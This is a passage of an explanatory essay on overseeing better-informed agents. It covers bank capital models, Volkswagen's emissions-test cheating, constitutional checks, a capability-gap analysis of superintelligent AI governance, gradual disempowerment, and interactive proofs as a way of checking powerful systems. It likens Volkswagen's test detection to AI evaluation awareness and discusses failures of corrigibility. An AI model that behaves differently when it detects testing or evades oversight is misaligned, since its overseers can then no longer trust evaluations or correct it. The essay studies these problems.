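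The errors were also largest where they reduced required capital the most. Under the capital formula, lowering an already small probability of default reduces the requirement sharply. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the predicted default rate was 0.06 percent and the actual rate was 0.53 percent, almost nine times as high. Banks needed capital equal to 1.9 percent of their unsecured lending to these firms, but accurate estimates would have required 6.1 percent. Banks with little capital to spare reported lower probabilities than other banks did for the same firm. Across all loans under approved models, accurate estimates would have raised the capital requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

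The problem was worst in new lending. Banks underestimated by 0.8 to 1 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. They did not simply lower their estimates for existing loans once they had approval, which supervisors would have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable information that nobody could verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers.

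Behn and colleagues take the interest rates as a sign that the banks knew they were underestimating risk. Banks charged higher rates on the loans they reported as safer, and supervisors did not see the rates on individual loans. This evidence is weaker than the evidence of underestimation itself. The researchers had to infer the rates from repayment records, and could do so for only a small share of loans. When they compared loans to the same firm, the rate was still one to two percentage points higher under approved models. But a firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them, so a difference in default risk cannot explain that gap.

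Random errors in the banks' models could also produce this pattern without any intent to mislead. A firm will tend to borrow from the bank whose model estimates the lowest risk for it, so the loans that banks make will look safer than they are. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. In either case, the banks ended up with less capital than the regulators intended.

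### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee itself produced more evidence against the models in 2013, when it asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. *Do not blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) reports that the assessments differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10 percent. Because the loans were identical, the variation came from the banks' methods and from differences between their supervisors.

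The Committee responded in 2017 with the output floor. A bank may still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the total under the standard weights. The supervisor does not have to find an error in the models, or even know whether there is one, for the floor to apply. In the Committee's example, a bank's models produce risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard weights produce 140, so the bank must use 72.5 percent of 140, or 101.5. At a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, it needs capital of 8.12, compared with 6.08 under its models alone and 11.2 under the standard weights.

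The EU is phasing in the floor, which is 55 percent in 2026 and will reach 72.5 percent in 2030, although banks can use lower weights for some loans until the end of 2032 and possibly for four years more. In 2026 the European Commission asked whether it should lower the floor or make the temporary relief permanent. Permanent relief would reduce requirements more by 2033 than the other options, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026). The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the EU's technical rules for banks, planned to advise before the end of the year on revising the capital rules, according to *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* (Wilkes, 2026). Arnal and Lannoo oppose any weakening and argue that many complaints are about losing a chance to exploit the rules.

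Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Prudential regulation in 2026* expected the British floor to reach its full level in 2030, as in the EU. In March 2026, American regulators instead proposed to stop the largest US banks from using internal models for credit risk, so their proposal has no general floor. These banks would keep their models for trading risk. Arnal and Lannoo point out that the standard measure could sometimes act as a ceiling there, in which case a bank could use the lower of the two figures.

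### Whether closer inspection helps

Supervisors who checked one model at a time would have struggled to notice what Behn and colleagues found. If a model covering 1,000 loans predicts that 1 percent will default, and the true rate is 1.5 percent, the supervisor expects 10 defaults and sees about 15. But even if the model were correct, there would be 15 or more defaults about one year in twelve, so the bank can plausibly blame bad luck. With 100,000 loans, the supervisor would expect 1,000 defaults and see about 1,500, which chance could hardly explain. In reality, a recession makes many firms default together, so supervisors need even more data than this.

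Intensive inspection did find problems. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank reviewed the models of the banks it supervises. Arnal and Lannoo report that the review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 percent of the amount under review.

*Back to the Roots of Internal Credit Risk Models* (Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues, 2021) followed 52 banks that had adopted internal models in 14 European countries. On average, their risk-weighted assets fell from 50 percent of total assets in 2007 to 35 percent in 2019. In countries with lax regulation, this share dropped when banks adopted the models and then kept falling. Where supervision was strict, it stayed fairly stable and later rose.

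Strict supervision that reduced underreporting would produce this pattern, but Böhnke and colleagues measured risk weights and did not compare predictions with defaults. They also suggest that authorities are strict mainly when their banks can afford it. Norway, for example, had profitable banks and tough requirements. Some of the difference may therefore come from the health of the banks.

Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, examined EU banks' loans to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024. Predicted defaults averaged 1.5 times actual ones, whereas in the earlier German data they were about a third too low. At some banks, however, predicted defaults were only half of actual ones. Between 3 and 17 percent of lending was in rating grades where the estimate was too low, depending on how much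 the test allowed for defaults that occur together.

Casellina and colleagues think better data and larger safety margins explain the recent improvement. The comparison with Germany is loose because the loans were of a different kind and government support during the pandemic probably kept some weak firms from defaulting. Even so, the internal models' large underestimates in the first years were evidently not permanent.

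### Paying a firm for what it knows

Economists have studied how to regulate a better-informed firm since at least 1982, when David Baron and Roger Myerson analysed a monopoly whose costs only the monopoly knows. Unlike the homeowner with the secretive builder, who could offer only one price, their regulator can offer several contracts, and the one the firm chooses reveals its costs.

Suppose a water company's cost per unit is either 2 or 4, with equal chances, and only the company knows which. Eight units are worth 48 to the public, six are worth 42 and four are worth 32. A regulator who knew the cost would buy eight units for 16 if it was 2, or six units for 24 if it was 4. The public would gain 32 in the first case and 18 in the second, an average of 25.

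If the regulator offers both contracts without knowing the cost, the cheap producer will claim to be expensive. It can then supply six units at a cost of 12 and collect 24, a profit of 12. The honest contract would give it no profit. To make honesty equally attractive, the regulator has to pay 12 more for the eight units, or 28 in total. (An efficient firm that gains nothing by lying is assumed to be honest.)

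The regulator can reduce this payment by making the lie less profitable. If the contract for expensive producers pays 16 for only four units, a cheap producer that chose it would make a profit of 8. The regulator then needs to pay the cheap producer only 24 for the eight units.

| Situation | Contract if the cost is 2 | Contract if the cost is 4 | Public's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows the cost | 8 units for 16 | 6 units for 24 | 25 |
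| Only the firm knows, same quantities | 8 units for 28 | 6 units for 24 | 19 |
| Only the firm knows, smaller second contract | 8 units for 24 | 4 units for 16 | 20 |

The last arrangement is the best the regulator can do here. On average, it leaves the public 5 worse off than if the regulator had full knowledge. Of this, 4 is extra profit for a cheap producer, and 1 is the value lost because an expensive producer supplies too little water.

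Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the theory in 1986 to regulators who can see a firm's costs but cannot tell whether high costs come from bad luck or lack of effort. The best policy is again to offer a choice of contracts. A firm that expects to cut its costs accepts a fixed price and keeps the savings, while a less efficient firm chooses a contract that reimburses most of its spending. Later work showed that such arrangements are hard to repeat. Once the water company has revealed that its cost is 2, the regulator will want to pay only 16 next year. A company that expects this will demand more money now or hide its efficiency.

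Basel II lacked an important part of this design. A bank that reported low risk needed less capital, but the rules contained no matching disadvantage to deter a bank with risky loans from reporting low risk too. The Basel Committee's 1996 rules for trading losses required banks to forecast each day how much they might lose, and deterred low forecasts by raising the capital requirement of any bank whose losses exceeded the forecast too often. This penalty was easier to apply to trading because a bank has about 250 daily results a year to compare with its forecasts, whereas a loan that looks safe may take years to default.

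The theory is fairly encouraging about knowledge gaps, since the regulator gives up some money and output but still gets the water. However, the theory assumes the regulator knows which costs are possible and can count the units delivered. If the firm can also falsify what it delivers, offering it a choice of contracts does not help.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. For decades, regulators checked these emissions in laboratories. A driver ran the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, so that every model faced the same test. The car's engineers therefore knew in advance what the test would involve.

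From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During a test on rollers, for instance, the wheels turn while the steering wheel barely moves. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. It cut them back on the road because full treatment used more fuel and wore out parts, and nitrogen oxide emissions then rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind.

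Volkswagen deliberately exploited a specification gap. The regulator wanted clean air, but the test measured emissions from cars on rollers. Other car makers also designed their engines around the test, and many European diesels were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen went further by making its cars behave differently when they detected the test. The nearest equivalent in AI is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

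Regulators had encountered this method of cheating before. In 1998, seven truck-engine makers settled with the US government over engines that passed the laboratory test but polluted more on the motorway. After that, the agencies still relied mainly on laboratory tests for cars.

The discovery came from an outside non-profit research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, which hoped to show that diesel cars sold in America were cleaner than those sold in Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California in 2013. A BMW mostly stayed near the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by a factor of 15 to 35, and a Volkswagen Passat by a factor of 5 to 20.

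The engineers published their results in May 2014 without knowing why the cars' emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were responsible. It recalled the cars for a software update, but emissions were still too high when California's regulator retested them. The American authorities then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

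The regulators knew less about Volkswagen's software than the company did. To expose the cheating, they needed only a measurement that the software could not detect as a test, and the power to keep cars off the market until the company gave an explanation consistent with that measurement.

### Limits, measurements and penalties

A crude limit such as the output floor protects a regulator from errors it cannot find, but it penalises banks whose low estimates are correct. If a risky company loan and a safe one have the same standard weight, a bank at the floor that replaces the risky loan with the safe one earns less interest and does not lower its capital requirement, as was also the case under Basel I. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) still favour simpler rules combined with strong capital standards in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*. Arnal and Lannoo say there is no evidence that capital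 requirements have restricted lending in the euro area.

The floor does not weaken as banks' models become more sophisticated, because it does not use them. But its strength depends on how accurate the standard weights are, and a better-informed bank can look for assets whose weights are too low. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed an EU stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue within months. Arnal and Lannoo cite it as an example of how far capital ratios can diverge from real risk. A floor would probably not have saved Dexia, because the bank relied heavily on short-term borrowing and held a lot of southern European government debt, which the standard rules weighted at zero.

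A regulator can avoid this problem when it can independently measure the outcome it cares about. Road tests measure exhaust fumes directly, but the results vary with hills, traffic, weather and driving style. When the EU made road tests compulsory for new diesel models in 2017, it allowed them to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit. For bank loans, the regulator can count defaults, but by the time it is clear that a bank underestimated them, the bank may already have failed.

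Heavy penalties can make up for infrequent detection. If cheating gains a firm 1 billion and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the firm gets better at hiding and the chance falls to one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 100 billion, which is more than most companies are worth. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so beyond some point increasing the fine adds no deterrence. Large fines also fall largely on shareholders and employees who knew nothing about the cheating, and may discourage firms from reporting their own mistakes.

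The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison. The company could have stopped selling cars in the United States, but it would have lost one of the world's largest markets and still faced claims over the cars already on the road.

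## Citizens, constitutions and expert institutions

American courts could send Volkswagen employees to prison because the US government is more powerful than any car maker. A government is also far more powerful than any of its citizens, yet in many countries citizens can sue it, criticise it and vote it out of office. This is the most serious counterexample to Hinton's claim that less intelligent systems rarely control more intelligent ones. Bowkis raised it in reply to Hinton, calling states and large corporations the best analogues of highly capable AI systems. States and corporations combine the knowledge and skills of many people, so they can do things no individual could, including enormous damage such as starting a war. Even so, people have mostly steered them, imperfectly, towards benefiting humanity.

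Bowkis also conceded that this has worked only when a few people influenced "a similarly powerful entity" to reward or punish the dangerous one. States impose sanctions on other states, for example, and the EU passes laws against disinformation on social media. Bowkis concluded that people might control an advanced AI by setting equally capable AI systems against it, perhaps in debates before a human judge. But under the test set out at the start, people may rely on such allies only if they control them, just as someone has to restrain the EU if it is used to restrain a social media company.

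A state also differs from a very intelligent machine. It outperforms individuals mainly at work that people can divide among themselves, such as building an airliner. Adding people helps much less with reasoning that has to happen in one head. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat an online team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. States are slow, and they consist of people whom other people can understand and persuade. A state therefore has vastly more force than a citizen and much more knowledge, but its advantage in skill is smaller, and the citizen is often faster.

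### Setting ambition against ambition

James Madison gave the classic account of how to restrain a government in *Federalist* 51, one of the newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788 that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He regarded elections as the primary control but also wanted "auxiliary precautions." He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," meaning that each branch of government should have the power to resist the others, and its members should have a personal reason to use it.

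The US president can veto a bill, but two thirds of both houses of Congress can override the veto. The president commands the army, but Congress decides whether to fund it. Federal judges serve for life and can refuse to apply a law that violates the Constitution. These checks don't require virtuous officials, because even a senator who cares only about power has a reason to stop a president from taking power from the Senate.

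The design depends on officials seeing their branch's power as their own. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that political parties have largely broken this connection. A member of Congress whose career depends on the president's party will often defend the president instead of Congress, so the branches restrain each other only when rivals control them.

Voters don't need to know how a policy works if they can see its results, although they sometimes blame the government for things it didn't cause. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that American voters have punished governments for droughts. An election also produces a public result, so if a losing incumbent refuses to leave, everyone learns at the same time that he has broken the rules. A court judgment against the government does the same for violations that are harder to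 see. But election results and court judgments have an effect only if enough people act on them.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explained why people sometimes act together against a ruler, but often do not, by treating the defence of rights as a coordination problem. Citizens can stop a ruler only if enough of them resist at once, but a ruler can exploit some of them and buy the support of the rest.

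Cason and Mui (2012) turned this model into a laboratory game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. In their game, two groups, A and B, each start with 8. The ruler takes 6 from A. Half of that is wasted, the ruler keeps 2, and B gets 1. Resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it works, and it works only if both groups resist.

| | B accepts | B resists |
|---|---|---|
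| A accepts | A has 2, B has 9 | A has 2, B has 8 |
| A resists | A has 1, B has 9 | A has 7, B has 7 |

B is better off accepting the ruler's action, whatever A does. A can foresee this and does not resist, because resisting alone would reduce its payoff from 2 to 1. The ruler therefore succeeds, even though the two groups could have stopped him and their combined payoff falls from 16 to 11. If he took 6 from each group instead, both would gain by resisting, provided that each expected the other to join in. A ruler who exploits everyone is therefore easier to stop than one who exploits only some groups.

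B's choice changes if the game repeats every year and each group resists only as long as the other has always done so. If B takes the bribe, it has 9 this year, but nobody resists again, so the ruler takes from both groups and B has 2 in every later year. If B resists, it has 7 this year and 8 in every later year, because the ruler gives up. Resisting therefore gives B 2 less now and 6 more in each later year. If B values each year's income at a fraction d of the previous year's, resisting is at least as good as taking the bribe when 6d/(1 − d) is at least 2, which means d must be at least a quarter. A ruler who expects resistance leaves both groups alone. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing, because the ruler respects them out of self-interest.

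The repeated game has bad stable outcomes too, including one in which the ruler exploits A forever and everyone accepts it. To avoid them, citizens need to agree in advance on what counts as a violation, and a constitution can list the violations. Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had weakened the Whig party with the support of the Tory party. When James II turned on the Tories too, leaders of both parties helped remove him. Parliament then drew up a declaration of things no monarch could do without its consent, such as raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime.

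In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe the rule of law as an equilibrium, in which each person's behaviour makes sense given what everyone else does and believes. On this view, a country cannot get the rule of law simply by copying the right institutions. Aid agencies spent two decades and billions of dollars introducing Western-style laws and courts in poor and post-communist countries, and Hadfield and Weingast judge that these efforts largely failed. They admit they cannot yet say how to build a legal order where none exists.

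Repetition may also protect citizens less than the model suggests, because it gives the ruler time to retaliate. Cason and Mui had 378 people, mostly students, play repeated versions of the game in groups of three. Repetition reduced exploitation, but rulers still divided and exploited the other two players at least half the time. They also punished favoured players who refused the bribe. In one version, nine rulers met resistance only from the favoured player in the first round and went on exploiting people, and eight of them made that player their next victim.

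Two changes to the rules helped the players resist. Exploitation fell substantially when they could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. Favoured players were also significantly more likely to resist when the experimenters hid their identity from the ruler. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates of resistance and exploitation whether individuals or groups made each decision. The experiments suggest that citizens' control depends partly on what the ruler cannot find out, but they cannot show how often real citizens would resist, because the players stood to lose only a few dollars.

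A wider knowledge gap would remove this protection. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and at least 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people, but could not prevent the protests that ended the regime. Software that read every message and identified every dissenter would need far fewer staff, and it would replace people who might sympathise with the protesters.

### How long the limits last

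Most national constitutions last less than a human lifetime. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined those written since 1789 and estimated that half end within about 19 years. A constant risk of 3.6 percent a year would produce that figure, and about three constitutions in a hundred would then survive a century. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were detailed, easy to amend and written with the participation of many groups. The link with participation fits Weingast's model, since groups that helped set the limits on a ruler are more likely to agree on when the ruler has crossed them.

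A constitution's lifespan is only a rough measure of control, because a country may replace its constitution to become a democracy, as Spain did in 1978, and some rulers ignore a constitution that remains in force. The V-Dem Institute measures government behavior more directly by combining ratings from thousands of country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies held 74 percent of the world's population, up from 50 percent in 2005. Democracy was declining in 44 countries and improving in 18, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005.

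The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. According to Nord and colleagues, the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, while the scores for elections stayed stable. This is roughly what one would expect from Levinson and Pildes's argument when one party holds both the presidency and Congress, as the Republicans did that year.

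The size of the worldwide decline depends on how countries are weighted. If every country has equal weight, the average level of democracy is 10 percent below its 2012 peak and back to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it is 30 percent below its 2003 peak and back to its 1978 level. In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that indicators more objective than expert ratings, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little global decline, and that experts might simply have become more pessimistic.

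Ten of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025 were reversing an earlier decline. Their citizens could regain control partly because the rulers who had taken it still depended on officials, soldiers and taxpayers, who could change sides.

### Experts whom the public cannot judge

Few voters could say whether their central bank should raise interest rates this month. Governments leave the decision to experts partly because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election and deal with the inflation later. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target of 2 percent and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in an open letter to the finance minister. Members of Parliament can question the Bank's officials, and Parliament can change the law that gives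 them their powers.

The public therefore judges the Bank mainly by its results. These are poor evidence in the short run, because interest rates take a year or two to have their full effect and inflation also responds to wars and oil prices. Outside economists help the public assess the Bank's decisions. They have the same training as its staff, see much of the same data and often disagree with the Bank in public. A central bank's overseers can thus draw on expertise equal to the bank's own, but only because some people outside it are as capable.

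The power to replace experts can also make things worse. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. He used his full control of the bank to impose this mistaken view, and annual inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022.

Courts are under similar supervision. In many countries elected politicians choose the senior judges, and a large enough majority can amend the constitution, but politicians cannot normally reverse an individual verdict. Judges publish their reasons, so other lawyers can check them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses a case in which such checking was impossible. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer kept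 the method secret. The court allowed judges to consult the program, with a warning about its limitations, but not to let it determine a sentence. Later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. A judge can treat such a program as an adviser only if the judge can form an opinion without it.

### When overseers can no longer judge

Rost argues that political theory has always taken cognitive comparability for granted, a rough equality of understanding between those who govern and the people they govern. Under this assumption, citizens may know less than a central banker, but they could follow the banker's reasoning if they studied it. To see what depends on the assumption, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution and gives it a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can override the system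 and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job, so any failure comes from the capability gap rather than bad intentions.

Rost tests the arrangement against six criteria and finds that four fail because of the gap itself:

| Criterion | What it requires | Result under a radical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails; needs new political theory |
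| Accountability | The system explains itself, and someone can penalise it | Unsolved; may yield to technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved; may yield to technical progress |
| Non-domination | It has no unchecked power to interfere with people | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails; better design may help |
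| Resilience | The rest of government can function without it | Fails; better design may help |

Legitimacy fails if people could not follow the system's reasoning even with complete access to it. Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's standard of non-domination, a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. A system that could defeat every challenge to its decisions would be in the master's position, however well it behaved. Subsidiarity fails gradually, because each time the system does well, legislatures have a reason to give it more to do, and in an emergency people will probably approve whatever it has already done. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system.

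Rost's most useful point is that a radical gap would weaken all the checks together, because each requires someone who can tell whether the system is performing well. The checks on a central bank are fairly independent. A bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer a legislature's questions, and politicians can replace its leaders if the answers are poor. Losing the ability to judge performance would resemble a mutation that disables several of a cell's defences.

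One objection is that Rost's criteria guarantee the result. They come from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand and contest decisions, but Rost applies them to a system that by definition exceeds citizens' understanding. Rost replies that the criteria give varied results for existing institutions, since central banks largely satisfy accountability while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that the criteria distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent system could ever have met them. Rost also calls a gap "radical" at the point where overseers can no longer judge well enough for the usual checks to work, so those checks fail under a radical gap partly by definition. The argument does not show where that point lies or whether any real system will reach it.

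The analysis also considers only one AI system. Rost accepts that several systems with different goals might check one another, as Bowkis proposed, and suggests limiting any such role to areas where people can judge the outcomes. If better tools made the system's reasoning understandable, the problem of legitimacy would become a technical one.

### If states no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the state without any sudden advance in AI or any hostile system. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight wars, staff offices and do other essential work. This lets citizens put pressure on the state by striking, emigrating or refusing orders. As AI systems take over this work, governments would have less reason to care what people want, even if elections continued. Each decision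 to replace people with AI might look sensible, and a government that held back could fall behind its rivals.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI displaces workers, who then cannot afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. Since no single system causes this, much of the remedy would depend on how society adopts AI and whether it provides for people who lose their jobs.

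The two-group game shows why a constitution might not help. A and B could stop the ruler together because he needed them. If machines supply his income and protection, even joint resistance by A and B fails. When he takes 6 from each group, a group that accepts is left with 2 and a group that resists is left with 1, whatever the other group does. Repeating the game makes no difference, because the groups no longer have anything to threaten him with.

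Some historical evidence supports the idea that people gain rights when the state needs them. Swedish campaigners for universal male suffrage used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their people, so they provide another test. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and concluded in 2011 that oil had not made them less democratic.

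Institutions can evidently go on protecting people whose labour the state does not need. Norway is the usual example. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered its main oil reserves in 1969, and Nord and colleagues still place it among the three most democratic countries in the world. Pensioners are a similar example, since they do little paid work but often have great influence because they vote. Yet Norway still relies on Norwegians to run its ministries, courts and army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, so neither example shows what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

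Another reply is that people would react before they lost their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose power. Workers who were losing their jobs could vote for restrictions on AI or go on strike, and companies would sell less to customers without wages, so progress might well slow. But strikes work only while employers still need the strikers, so workers who waited until most jobs had gone would have little leverage.

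## Weak verifiers and powerful provers

Voters who cannot follow a central banker's reasoning have to judge the bank by its results or trust other economists. Computer scientists have found ways to check mathematical claims without doing either. In an interactive proof, a powerful system called the prover tries to convince a weaker overseer, called the verifier, that a statement is true. The theory assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power and will lie whenever lying helps. The verifier can do only a modest amount of computing, but it can ask random questions that the prover cannot predict.

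Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are different colours, the friend can always tell. If they are the same colour, even a very clever friend can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the man can be confident that the balls differ, although they still look the same to him.

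Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar idea the same year. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement. The protocol must also be sound, meaning no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false statement except with small probability.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

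The test with the balls settles only one question, but the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced around 1990, can be used to answer a very large family of questions. The verifier needs the sum of a polynomial over many inputs but can evaluate the polynomial only once.

A small example uses g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 3, 3, 4 and 6, so the true total is 16. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. For example, 113 becomes 12.

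The prover claims that the total is 16. It sums g over y alone, which leaves a polynomial in one variable, (X + 3) + (3X + 3) = 4X + 6, and sends this to the verifier. The values at X = 0 and X = 1 should add up to the claimed total, and the verifier confirms that 6 + 10 = 16.

The verifier does not yet know whether 4X + 6 is the right polynomial. It picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates 4 × 5 + 6 = 26. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 26, so it sends g(5, Y) = 10Y + 8. The verifier confirms that 8 + 18 = 26, picks another random number, say 7, and calculates 10 × 7 + 8 = 78. Finally it calculates g(5, 7) for itself, gets 70 + 5 + 3 = 78, and accepts the claim. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) calls this last check "the most crucial part", because it is the only time the verifier calculates g.

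A prover that claims 17 cannot send the true line, 4X + 6, because its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 10, which don't add up to 17. It has to send a different line, such as 5X + 6, whose values are 6 and 11. Two different lines modulo 101 have the same value for at most one X, and these two agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover can answer honestly from then on and won't be caught. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend the value 31 when the true value is 26. It then needs a second false line, such as 15Y + 8, which agrees with the true line 10Y + 8 only at 0. If the verifier then picks 7, the false line gives 113, which is 12 modulo 101. The verifier calculates the true value, 78, and rejects the claim.

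Whatever lines the prover chooses, it has at most one lucky number in each round. Its chance of escaping detection is therefore at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2 percent. Five runs with fresh random numbers reduce this to about three in a billion.

This calculation holds however powerful the prover is. A prover with unlimited computing power can find the best possible lie, but even that lie works only if the verifier later picks one particular number out of 101.

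The verifier's questions must be unpredictable. A prover that knew the first number would be 5 could send 60X + 29. Its values at 0 and 1 are 29 and 89, which add up to 118, or 17 modulo 101. Its value at 5 is 329, or 26 modulo 101, which matches the true value. The prover could answer honestly from then on, and the verifier would accept the wrong total. Volkswagen exploited a similar weakness in predictable emissions tests.

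The verifier must also reject any message that is not a straight line. A more complicated polynomial could equal 7 at X = 0 and agree with 4X + 6 everywhere else, so the verifier would miss it 100 times out of 101. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) notes that soundness depends on checking the degree of each message. Its general bound on the chance of error is the number of variables times the degree of the polynomial, divided by how many numbers the verifier can choose from. Here the bound would be 4/101, because there are two variables and the term 2xy has degree 2. Accepting only straight lines lowers it to 2/101.

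The verifier saves much more work on larger sums. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ terms, more than any computer could add up, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. If the polynomial has degree 300 and the verifier picks from about 2⁶¹ numbers, the verifier accepts a false claim less than once in 70 trillion attempts.

Computer scientists can turn many other questions into sums of this kind. The statement "x or y is true", for instance, becomes x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values over all four combinations of x and y gives 3, the number of combinations that make the statement true.

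### How much a verifier can check

According to *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026), sum-check showed that interactive proofs were far more powerful than researchers had believed, and it led to Adi Shamir's theorem that two sets of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers a verifier can check through an interactive proof in polynomial time, meaning that the verifier's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

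The board game Hex shows how surprising this is. A computer can find out whether the first player can force a win from a given position by trying every continuation one at a time. This takes little memory, because the computer can reuse the same memory for each continuation, but on a large board it could take longer than the age of the universe. A prover that had somehow worked out the answer could convince a verifier of it in a reasonable time, without the verifier having to understand the winning strategy or play a game.

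A verifier can check even more if it can question two provers separately. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed this arrangement in 1988, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund soon proved that MIP, the set of problems that a verifier can check with several provers, equals NEXP. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, so a verifier could not read them in full.

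The second prover helps because the verifier can question the two provers separately and compare their answers, as police do with two suspects. Suppose two provers claim that they can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The verifier picks a random border and asks the first prover for the colours on both sides. It asks the second prover for the colour of one of those two countries, chosen at random. It checks that the first prover's two colours differ and that the second prover's answer agrees with the first's.

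If no such colouring exists, the provers will eventually contradict each other. The second prover sees only the name of a country, so its possible answers amount to one fixed colouring of the map. In that colouring, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. When the verifier asks about that border, the first prover has to name two different colours, so it disagrees with the second prover about at least one of the countries. On a map with 50 borders, the verifier therefore catches the provers at least once in 100 rounds on average. After 1,000 rounds, their chance of escaping is less than 1 in 20,000.

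This method would almost never find the error on a map with 2¹⁰⁰ borders. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved that problem by having the provers answer questions about a polynomial that encodes the solution. A false solution then produces errors almost everywhere, so a few random questions can find one.

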